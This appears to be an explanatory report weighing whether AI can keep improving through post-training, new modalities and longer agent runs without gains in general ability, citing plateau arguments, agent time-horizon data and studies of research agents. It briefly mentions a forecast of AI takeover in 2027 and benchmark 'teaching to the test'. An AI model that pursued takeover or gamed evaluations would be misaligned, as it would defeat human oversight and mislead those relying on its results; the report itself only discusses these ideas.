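# Whether AI can keep improving through post-training, new modalities and longer agent runs without large jumps in intelligence

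## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Over the next two years, researchers enabled such models to handle images, audio and video and to work through problems more methodically, while progress in other respects looked far less steady, according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025). People who follow the field disagree about whether the models also became much more intelligent in that time, and whether they soon will. Because "intelligence" is a loose word, this report uses the narrower term "general ability" to mean a model's ability to do well across many unlike tasks, including tasks its developers never trained it for.

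Some forecasters hold that AI can keep improving for years while general ability rises only a little. They expect models to take in and produce more kinds of data, known as modalities, and to carry out longer action chains, or sequences of steps on a single task. They also expect developers to tune models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They do not expect a large jump, in which a new model stands well above the trend of earlier ones. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (August 2025), the writer Cal Newport compared the first stage of training to building a car and everything afterwards to souping it up.

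Part of this picture is widely accepted. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from work on a model after its initial training. People disagree about whether general ability rises along with these improvements, and how much it matters if it doesn't.

### Three claims in one

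The forecast bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- (a) Useful progress can come from new modalities, helpfulness tuning and longer action chains alone.
- (b) Near-term progress will consist of these.
- (c) Progress of this kind will not transform the economy or AI research.

Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, show how large the difference is. Suppose one company built both from the same pretrained network. Alder is a chatbot. An insurance clerk pastes in a claimant's letter and gets back a draft reply. For Birch, the company added image input, tuned the answers to suit clerks, and trained the model to operate the clerk's own software. Birch reads photographs of a damaged car, looks up the policy and fills in the form, and it processes two hundred claims overnight. Both models score the same on unfamiliar puzzles that they must answer immediately and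 without tools. Birch is much more useful than Alder with no gain in general ability, which is enough to make (a) true.

This does not support claim (b). The same company may also have spent the year training a larger network that beats Alder and Birch on the puzzles by a wide margin, and may release it in the spring. Near-term progress would then include a rise in general ability, even though the other route worked. Claim (c) can also fail. Suppose the company uses ten thousand copies of Birch in its own laboratory to write, run and fix the code for experiments, and its researchers get through three years of experiments in one. AI research would then have tripled its pace using a model with no more general ability, as measured by the puzzles, than last year's chatbot.

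Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. One convincing case is enough to establish (a), which few people dispute. Slashdot's *OpenAI and Others Seek New Path To Smarter AI* (2024) reported that chief executives including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said that, in the worst case, there would still be plenty of room to build products on existing technology. That statement is about products and leaves open what the next models will be like. Establishing (b) requires knowing what developers will train next and what the results will be. Joseph Gonzalez, in *General intelligence*, came close to asserting it for 2025. He expected progress in training the underlying models to slow, and hoped for an "explosion of innovation" in the tools and agents built on them. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* argues the opposite, on the grounds that models have gained so many new skills in a few years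 that "improvement without new skills" is a strong prediction at odds with recent history. Claim (c) depends on what happens in offices and laboratories at least as much as on the models. Newport leaned towards it when he concluded that later-stage training yields incrementally better products but not the leaps that the industry's bolder predictions require.

### How developers make and use a current system

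Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Engineers split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and zero only when p is one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct next token at each point. Engineers can train models on pictures and sound in a similar way after converting them into a suitable form.

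Pretraining runs are also the largest single risks that AI developers take. Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) reports that a run can cost tens of millions of dollars and last for months, that hardware may fail during it, and that researchers may not learn how good the model is until the end. "Scaling up" pretraining means repeating it with a larger model, more data and more computation.

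The result is a base model, which is the model before any later tuning. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes an awkward assistant, because it has only learned to continue text. If a user asks it a question, it may well write five more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

Post-training covers all training after that point. One form of it, helpfulness tuning, turns the base model into an assistant. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) describes the usual method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare answers to the same request, and a separate "reward model" learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement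 learning on checkable tasks uses the same last step but replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a number matches the known solution or code passes its tests. The reward then depends on correctness, which is only loosely related to human approval.

Training on checkable tasks is central to the reasoning model, a model that has learned to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that o1 breaks a problem into steps but shows users only the final answer and a count of the hidden tokens that preceded it. Generating those tokens costs money and takes time. It also uses inference compute, the computation done when a model is used rather than trained. A developer can use inference compute to produce one longer chain of thought, or several candidate answers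 from which the system picks the best. In OpenAI's own results, o1's scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) took this pattern as a sign of a shift away from scaling training alone.

An agent is a model that acts in steps with tools, seeing the result of each step before it takes the next. Asked about flights to Lisbon, a chatbot writes a paragraph, while an agent opens the airline's site, reads the fares, finds that the cheap one has sold out, tries the day before and fills in the booking form. This whole sequence is the agent's action chain. The agent and the chatbot may use the same base model.

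People debating this claim often use two measures, time horizons and capability indexes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

People use the word "plateau" for three different events. Suppose a measure has been rising by 12 points a year. If it stays the same the following year, it has gone flat. If it rises by 5, its growth has slowed. If it rises by 12 again and people still complain that nothing is happening, it is growing as fast as before, but the progress has become dull to the people living through it.

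*AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, a late 2024 essay in neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, gives an example of the flat measure. It reports no significant progress by any model since early 2023 on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, a large set of questions on subjects from mathematics to law. Flat scores can mean that models have stopped improving or that the test has little room left for higher scores, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

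In news reports, "plateau" usually means slower progress rather than none. For example, an article may describe a new model as a smaller improvement than the last one. AI could still improve a good deal over five years during a plateau of this kind.

Dullness is harder to define because it depends on the observer. Someone who uses a model for recipes and emails will notice little when it improves at competition mathematics. Expectations matter too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Newport judged it against the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Neither judgment shows how fast models were improving. One early forecast, *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, expected models to keep improving through any felt "lull in progress", which it placed in the period before they could control robots or work as agents over long spans.

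People also confuse a plateau with being far from a goal. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to hypothetical systems that match or exceed people on many intellectual tasks. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* answers critics who see no advance in "core intelligence" since GPT-4 by saying that AI has not been plateauing, but that AGI is not near. Both can be true, because AI can improve quickly and still be far from AGI. A claim that AI has plateaued therefore means little unless it specifies how progress is measured.

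### From a 2021 scenario to the first reasoning models

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) described something like claim (b) in *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, imagined the future of AI one year at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly follow. In his 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train, and going further looks hard. No substantially bigger models appear in his 2024. Companies "spend their money fine-tuning and distilling and playing around with their models", where distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. By 2025 it is fashionable to have models "run longer" before they answer, in arrangements of many cooperating parts that he called bureaucracies. In 2026 AI assistants start doing serious economic work,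 though world economic growth has not sped up.

Kokotajlo later explained this sequence, in which each step builds on the existing model, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it to generate text well, which produces a chatbot. The step after that is to train it to write "notes to self" on the way to a better answer, and then to have several agents call on one another and review each other's work.

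However, he should not count as an early believer in the whole bundle. In *What 2026 looks like*, models grow from half a trillion parameters in 2023 to trillions by 2025, and the assistants of 2026 needed "bigger and more advanced models". More importantly, he added a note after ChatGPT's release saying that the proper continuation of the story had AI taking over in 2027. He had stopped writing because the takeover was difficult to write about. So he forecast several years that resemble (b) but drew the opposite conclusion to (c) from them.

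In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways". AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) took him to believe that making models larger would not necessarily bring further advances. His stated reason, as Meyer (2023) reported it in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, was milder. He wanted developers to aim at "rapidly increasing capability" instead of counting parameters, and would welcome a smaller model, or several small ones together, that did the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters* recounts his comparison with the old race for faster chip clock speeds. Phone chips kept getting more powerful after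 people stopped caring about clock speed. Altman was talking about the size of models, and he expected their capabilities to keep growing. Meyer also pointed to a likely commercial motive, since GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train.

OpenAI released a preview version of o1 on 12 September 2024. According to Reuters, the company made the o1 series by further training base models like GPT-4. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, cited a precedent from his poker research, in which letting a program think for 20 seconds on a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much the method would improve language models.

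Two months later, several press reports described disappointing results from pretraining. The first was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of "GPT" AI Improvements Slows*, about a model code-named Orion. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was markedly smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming. On 11 November Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The remark was widely repeated because he had been an early advocate of scaling.

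A Bloomberg article, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, extended the story to three companies. Google's next Gemini model was reportedly falling short of internal hopes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older version by less than its size and cost warranted. OpenAI's Orion did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, which is the detail about the model most relevant to general ability. Two insiders attributed this partly to a shortage of coding data.

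These reports rely largely on unnamed employees, who describe slower improvement in unreleased models. Sutskever said "plateaued" about one stage of training, and in the same interview he said that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that week that the scaling laws, the observed relation between more computation and better models, were "empirical regularities" rather than laws of nature, but that he would bet on them continuing. Altman predicted that agents would be the next thing to feel like a giant breakthrough.

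*Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records that OpenAI invited applications to test o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. By then, there were two incompatible interpretations of the new models. Hoel thought they combined an old technique, searching through many possible answers, with a core that had stopped getting smarter. OpenAI regarded the training behind them as a method it had barely begun to use, and planned to apply it to more and bigger base models.

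## The view that general ability has levelled off

Hoel's interpretation of the first reasoning models is one version of the plateau view, which holds that general ability has nearly levelled off. Thane Ruthenis gave a fuller version in *A Bear Case* in March 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He expected models to keep improving, with steep diminishing returns, along dimensions that would "decouple from the intuitive 'getting generally smarter' metric". He thought no known method of improving them would lead to AGI.

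Ruthenis expected somebody to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of that. One reader who shared most of his opinions about language models replied that this conclusion did not follow from them. Ruthenis's argument about language models has five premises and does not depend on this forecast.

### Ruthenis's premises

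Scaling laws describe how a model's average prediction error falls as developers enlarge its pretraining run. Researchers often express this error as perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a bigger run might bring that down to 8. Ruthenis accepted that such gains would continue but denied that they measure general intelligence or usefulness. An employer couldn't tell from a fall from 10 to 8 whether the model can now find the fault in a payroll program. He thought GPT-4.5 supported this view because it wrote a little better than GPT-4 but was otherwise not much of an advance, although he admitted in a footnote that it had slightly exceeded his expectations.

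Reinforcement learning could make up for this if its benefits carried over to many other tasks, but Ruthenis thought they mostly would not. He expected it to turn models into tools that work reliably on fixed tasks with easily checked answers but fail outside them. Having AI systems grade answers that no program can check might help, but only by a fixed amount. He doubted that faster checking of conjectures would produce new paradigms, even in mathematics.

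He wrote that if AI "solved" mathematics, he could not estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. This exception looks more important now than it did in 2025. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One proof falls far short of solving mathematics, but it is a much bigger advance than a subtle improvement in writing style.

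The central premise is that a language model that can do one task may fail at a very similar one, whereas we usually assume that a person could do both. Ruthenis described a model's competence as a set of points in the space of problems, plus the immediate neighbourhood of each point, where the points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data. He allowed that models generalize somewhat, but "dramatically less" than people suppose. For example, a clerk who can calculate the refund on a cancelled insurance policy with monthly payments can also do it for quarterly payments. On Ruthenis's account, a model might get every monthly case right and still fail on the quarterly ones, because its training data contained only monthly cases. This would explain why users find it so hard to predict what an agent will get wrong.

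Ruthenis suspected that models feel smarter with each release partly because people mistake a more appealing personality for greater intelligence. He cited an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, after which users said that it felt much smarter, though OpenAI seemed to have improved only its manner. He had made the same mistake with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, whose summaries struck him as intelligent until he looked at them more closely. Users also contribute more than they realize. Someone who asks for ten ideas and develops the only good one has done the hard part but may credit the model.

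Newport describes an episode that fits this premise. Within days of GPT-5's release, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. But users' preference for a model is a poor measure of its general ability.

The last premise is about long tasks. According to Ruthenis, real agency means staying on course when a task becomes very complex relative to the templates the model memorized in training. He thought models were still as bad at this as in the days of GPT-3.5. Coding agents broke down when a program became too complicated, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident. In his view, memorizing more templates delays the failure but doesn't remove its cause. He therefore distrusted the time horizons published by METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. Before reading METR's work, he had guessed that its test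 tasks might be unrealistically tidy, and he then found that METR itself listed systematic differences between its tasks and real work.

If all five premises hold, progress would look much like the forecast that began this discussion. Most of the premises depend on one of them, that a model's competence stays close to its training data. If competence instead spreads well beyond that data, reinforcement learning on mathematics could improve other kinds of reasoning, and an agent could handle a long task that matches no template.

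Readers disputed the argument in the comments below the essay. One challenged anyone who thinks generalization is limited to design a test that models cannot master without a crucial innovation, since models keep mastering the tests people design. Another replied that those tests remain in use only because they are easy to score, and proposed having models play unfamiliar games or find and finish jobs on freelancing sites. A METR researcher agreed that relying on easily scored tests was a major limitation of a paper then in preparation.

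Another dispute was over whether small improvements can add up to AGI. Ruthenis pointed out that nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A reader replied by citing a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15. This shows that many small steps can make training much more efficient, but not whether they can produce a different kind of system, which Ruthenis doubted.

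He also wrote that he was not fully committed to his model, and that he had "nagging doubts" about whether he was the one arguing against the evidence.

### Newport, Hoel and Marcus

Newport reached a similar conclusion from the industry's recent history. In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 impressed people because their developers had made the models larger and pretrained them on more text. When scaling up began to bring smaller gains after GPT-4, companies turned to post-training around autumn 2024. They could still report progress, but the improvements were "much more focused than before".

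Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's, despite higher benchmark scores. This is a fair challenge to the benchmarks but weak evidence about the models, because a company can take years to reorganize its work around a new tool. Newport's history also has a gap, because small gains after GPT-4 could mean either that larger pretraining runs no longer helped much or that the runs had not been much larger. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because they did not know how much computation the disappointing models had used.

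Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective makes two arguments besides the flat benchmark scores. He suspected that some of the apparent progress was "teaching to the test", because private benchmarks often showed less consistent improvement than the public ones that developers advertise. He also objected to the amount of computation that reasoning models need. OpenAI's chart of o1's results in mathematics plots accuracy on a linear scale against computation on a logarithmic one. A straight line on such a chart means that accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(computation), so each gain of b points requires ten times as much computation. If b were 20, raising a score from 40% to 80% would take a hundred times the computation.

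Hoel's deeper objection was that search is not intelligence. He asked whether one Einstein or a thousand physics undergraduates would be more likely to make a breakthrough in physics, and chose Einstein. He argued that however much a system searches, it remains "fundamentally bounded by the place you started". But one of his own examples, Google DeepMind's olympiad mathematics system AlphaProof, counts against this, because it searches for proofs and then trains on the ones it finds. Each round of training gives the model a new starting point, so his limit applies only if the training adds little. Researchers have since studied how much it adds in experiments on reinforcement learning.

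Hoel acknowledged that earlier critics had been "early by several orders of magnitude" in declaring that AI was hitting a wall. He wrote that Marcus had relied heavily on the claim that these systems cannot reason about causes, which Hoel thought they obviously could by 2024.

### How long OpenAI's agents work without help

Much of the case so far rests on impressions and on models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides newer evidence from tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

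Naam found that agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their time horizon at an 80% success rate at only roughly 15 minutes, and found July's results similar to the average for the whole period. An agent with an independent 86% chance of success on each such task would complete ten in a row only about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation only illustrates why Naam thinks that autonomous research projects lasting weeks are not close.

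Standard tests suggest much longer time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam extrapolated a horizon of about four hours from its score on a capability index, 16 times the figure he read from OpenAI's chart. If Ruthenis is right to be suspicious of tidy test tasks, we would expect a gap of this kind.

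Naam acknowledged that this was not "an apples-to-apples comparison", since OpenAI's researchers and METR set different tasks. The result is also fragile because of the 80% threshold: if agents fail or need help on 14% of even the shortest tasks, they have already used up most of the 20% that the threshold allows. Researchers may step in because they gave a vague instruction or changed their minds, and these interruptions shorten the horizon however capable the agent is.

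OpenAI drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data. It reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July across several levels of difficulty, and that agents under human direction could now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. These statements are compatible with Naam's reading, because agents can succeed more often with human help while the length of their unaided work barely changes. Researchers also delegated more complex work as the year went on, which could hide an improvement if the tasks in each time group became harder.

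Naam does not believe in a general plateau either. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he thinks it is already superhuman in some domains where programs can check the answers. He disputes the idea that AI research will soon become a runaway process without people. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published his essay, summarizes two opposing arguments. METR, which had access to unpublished Anthropic data, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models suddenly improved, because in both, developers can check the results and let models practise thousands of times. Neither argument explains the short unaided horizon, but both suggest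 that AI could greatly speed up research despite it. Even then, general ability might not improve. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains.

### Two papers by agents, and two rejections

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research questions instead of single tasks. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights could isolate and control its personality traits. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

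For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6.

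The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' opening ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the original authors started with.

The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulties. The one working on the alarm discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no alarm using the model's internal workings could do better than simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents could ask for AI-written reviews. When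 their own reviewing agents never recommended acceptance, the two added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This pattern fits Ruthenis's account of long tasks, in which an agent does well while the work follows a familiar approach but struggles when it has to find a new one. But the collaborators on the study disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others blamed faulty logic or a tendency to stick to an early belief. The study's design may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

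The study had only five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they disclosed this. The agents had six days, while the original authors had worked for months. The team judged the agents by a conference's standards and did not compare them with a person given the same six days.

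To answer the objection that their software had held the model back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent improved on the first by finding a realistic dataset, but it again ran inadequate experiments and made no original contribution. It also spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. The second run makes it less likely that a fault in the first setup explains the poor results, but it does not show how stronger models would perform. The team could not test Anthropic's best model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

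More fundamentally, a single test cannot reveal a plateau. It can show that the agents of mid-2026 were poor at open-ended research, but not whether they had improved over the previous year. The study's only comparison hints at improvement, since pilot runs of the same model without reasoning produced worse papers. The team plans to repeat the method with newer models, which would begin to show a trend.

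### What could test the premises

Researchers can test all five of Ruthenis's premises, some much more easily than others.

| Premise | What would count against it | What makes the test difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prediction error brings little general usefulness | Larger base models do much better across unlike tasks after identical post-training | Outsiders rarely get base models that differ only in scale |
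| Reinforcement learning spreads little beyond checkable tasks | Training on mathematics or code improves work that no program can grade | People have to grade that work, and they disagree |
| Competence consists of trained points and their surroundings | Models solve problems far from anything in their training data | Developers seldom let outsiders inspect the data |
| People mistake a pleasant personality for intelligence | Users still pick out the more able model when testers give both the same manner | A change of manner can also change the content |
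| Long tasks fail once they outgrow learned templates | Time horizons grow as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones | Messy tasks take a long time and are hard to score |

Supporters of the premise about trained points can defend it against almost any result. Whenever a model solves a new problem, they can say that the training data must have contained something similar. Ruthenis came close to this when he attributed the impression of wider generalization to our poor knowledge of what the data contain. A fair test would have to settle in advance which problems count as far from the data. Unpublished research questions are good candidates, provided that supporters agree beforehand to treat success on them as evidence against the premise.

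The problem with long tasks is measuring performance outside tidy test environments. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure that gap so far include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

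## Two opposing views: trained skill is enough, or general ability is still rising

Two other views conflict with the plateau view. The sufficiency view is that developers can train models so thoroughly on valuable tasks that weakness on unfamiliar tasks will hardly limit the models' effects. The continued-growth view is that general ability is still rising.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

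Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. A tax adviser relies mostly on crystallized intelligence to fill in a familiar return, but she would need fluid intelligence if the government replaced the whole tax code.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applied this distinction to large language models (LLMs) in 2026. He thinks their fluid intelligence is much lower than their crystallized intelligence, and that they make up for it with very broad knowledge and rules of thumb that are mostly specific to one domain. The two kinds of intelligence are closely correlated in people because our time for learning and our memories are limited, so someone who passes exams in law, medicine and physics is probably quick to learn new things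 in general. A model can pass all three after reading far more than any person could, so its results make it look better at new problems than it is. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of this mistake. Its author once thought that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean AGI, but models reached that level while remaining mediocre at many other tasks.

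Greenblatt further divides fluid intelligence into adapting within a short task and learning efficiently over a longer period, and thinks models are relatively better at adapting. For example, a model might pick up an unfamiliar card game from a page of rules but improve much less than a person would from a month of playing it.

*Knowledge, reasoning, and superintelligence* defines the terms differently. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs with very little thought, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence is how much it improves by thinking as much as it can. If a model scores 30% when it answers at once and 75% after a long chain of thought, its fluid intelligence on that test is 45 points. Fluid intelligence in this sense is easier to measure than in Greenblatt's, but a model could gain the same 45 points by applying a method it had practised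 on thousands of similar problems.

Even success on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar is open to interpretation. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence. A reader of *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* reported that Google's Gemini 3 had referred to green and magenta squares while solving such a puzzle, although its input contained only numbers. The model apparently knew the test's usual colour scheme, so the format was not new to it, though it may still have worked out the rule for itself.

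Lack of practice could also explain some failures that look like weak fluid intelligence. Developers train models on millions of short puzzles and bug fixes, but on very few tasks that last for days. People who blame weak fluid intelligence reply that someone who had only done varied eight-hour school projects could probably manage a year-long one after a difficult start. Their opponents point out that university students who have only written short essays often struggle with their first long paper. Both sides accept that people need far fewer examples than models do.

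### Automating AI research with trained skill

Greenblatt still expects AI to fully automate AI research, more likely than not within about five and a half years, and he gives a 25% chance that it happens within two and a half. He thinks those systems, like today's, will be much better at some things than others, because developers will have trained them heavily on the relevant tasks. He expects AI to overtake people in everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after it automates AI research.

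The sufficiency view requires only that a model can do most of a good human researcher's job with far less fluid intelligence than the researcher has. He does not claim that fluid intelligence will stand still in the meantime.

His best evidence comes from large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering). On these tasks, an agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat the process for as long as its budget allows. It may make foolish mistakes, but it can usually find and undo them.

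Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance, much of it reusable, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. They did much worse when he asked them to improve an AI method that experts had already optimized, making between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones deserved more effort.

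This supports the sufficiency view's premise more than its conclusion. Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that little current AI research consists of such easily checked tasks, because most of it requires expensive experiments or good judgment. He also thought agents' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general skills, but he argued that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would speed up research a great deal if people supplied the ideas. A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum attributed the longest successes mainly to the projects being easy to split up and delegate, rather than to training. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who knew little about the project.

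Critics' more basic objection is that it isn't clear how models that remain weak at new problems would invent a system that is strong at them. Supporters answer that most AI research consists of trying fairly obvious ideas, and that AI could free human researchers to concentrate on the rest. But the rest might take most of the time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) when a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster. If AI did 80% of research instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times faster. Computers and compilers also saved researchers a great deal of time, but those savings did not bring AGI by any predictable date.

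*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes two possible outcomes. In the first, AI makes programmers much more productive, but expensive experiments and the need for expert judgment still limit research, so companies might achieve a tenfold speed-up only after years of effort. In the second, models develop better intuitions about AI research than people have, because human working memory is small and people have poor intuitions about very high-dimensional systems. The post gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow progress relative to the middle forecast of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group.

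If trained skill is enough, the first AI systems to match expert researchers may be quite narrow. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog thought companies might build top-level AI researchers whose other abilities were only slightly better than existing models'.

### Unhobbling

An older argument holds that models already have much of the ability they need. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a chatbot to a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind, and who would do badly however clever they were. He called removing obstacles like this "unhobbling". The obstacles he listed included a lack of tools, a short memory and no time to think.

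He gives several examples of large gains. On difficult reasoning problems, writing out a chain of thought helped more than a tenfold increase in training computation. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a program that organized its work as an agent. METR's comparison is the most informative because the base model stayed the same. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the agent tasks, the version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and supporting software completed nearly 40%.

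These results show that a company can make a model much more useful without another pretraining run. Post-training may have taught the model new skills as well as bringing out ones it already had, so the results do not show that the ability was there all along. In another of his examples, people liked a small model tuned for helpfulness as much as an untuned model over 100 times larger, but that comparison has the further weakness of measuring preference rather than ability.

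Aschenbrenner expected the most from giving models time to think. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and catch its own errors, and so work usefully for much longer. OpenAI released its preview of o1 three months after he published this.

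He also tried to estimate how much training extra thinking could replace. In experiments on the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less in training. If language models behaved similarly, he estimated that 10,000 times more thinking might match the effect of 1,000 times more pretraining, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But Hex, like Brown's poker example, is weak evidence about language models.

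Aschenbrenner did not think unhobbling would be enough without better base models. His best guess was that effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow about 100,000-fold from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He therefore belongs as much to the continued-growth view as to the sufficiency view. He also admitted that unhobbling might fall short of his hopes and leave us with expert chatbots instead of expert co-workers.

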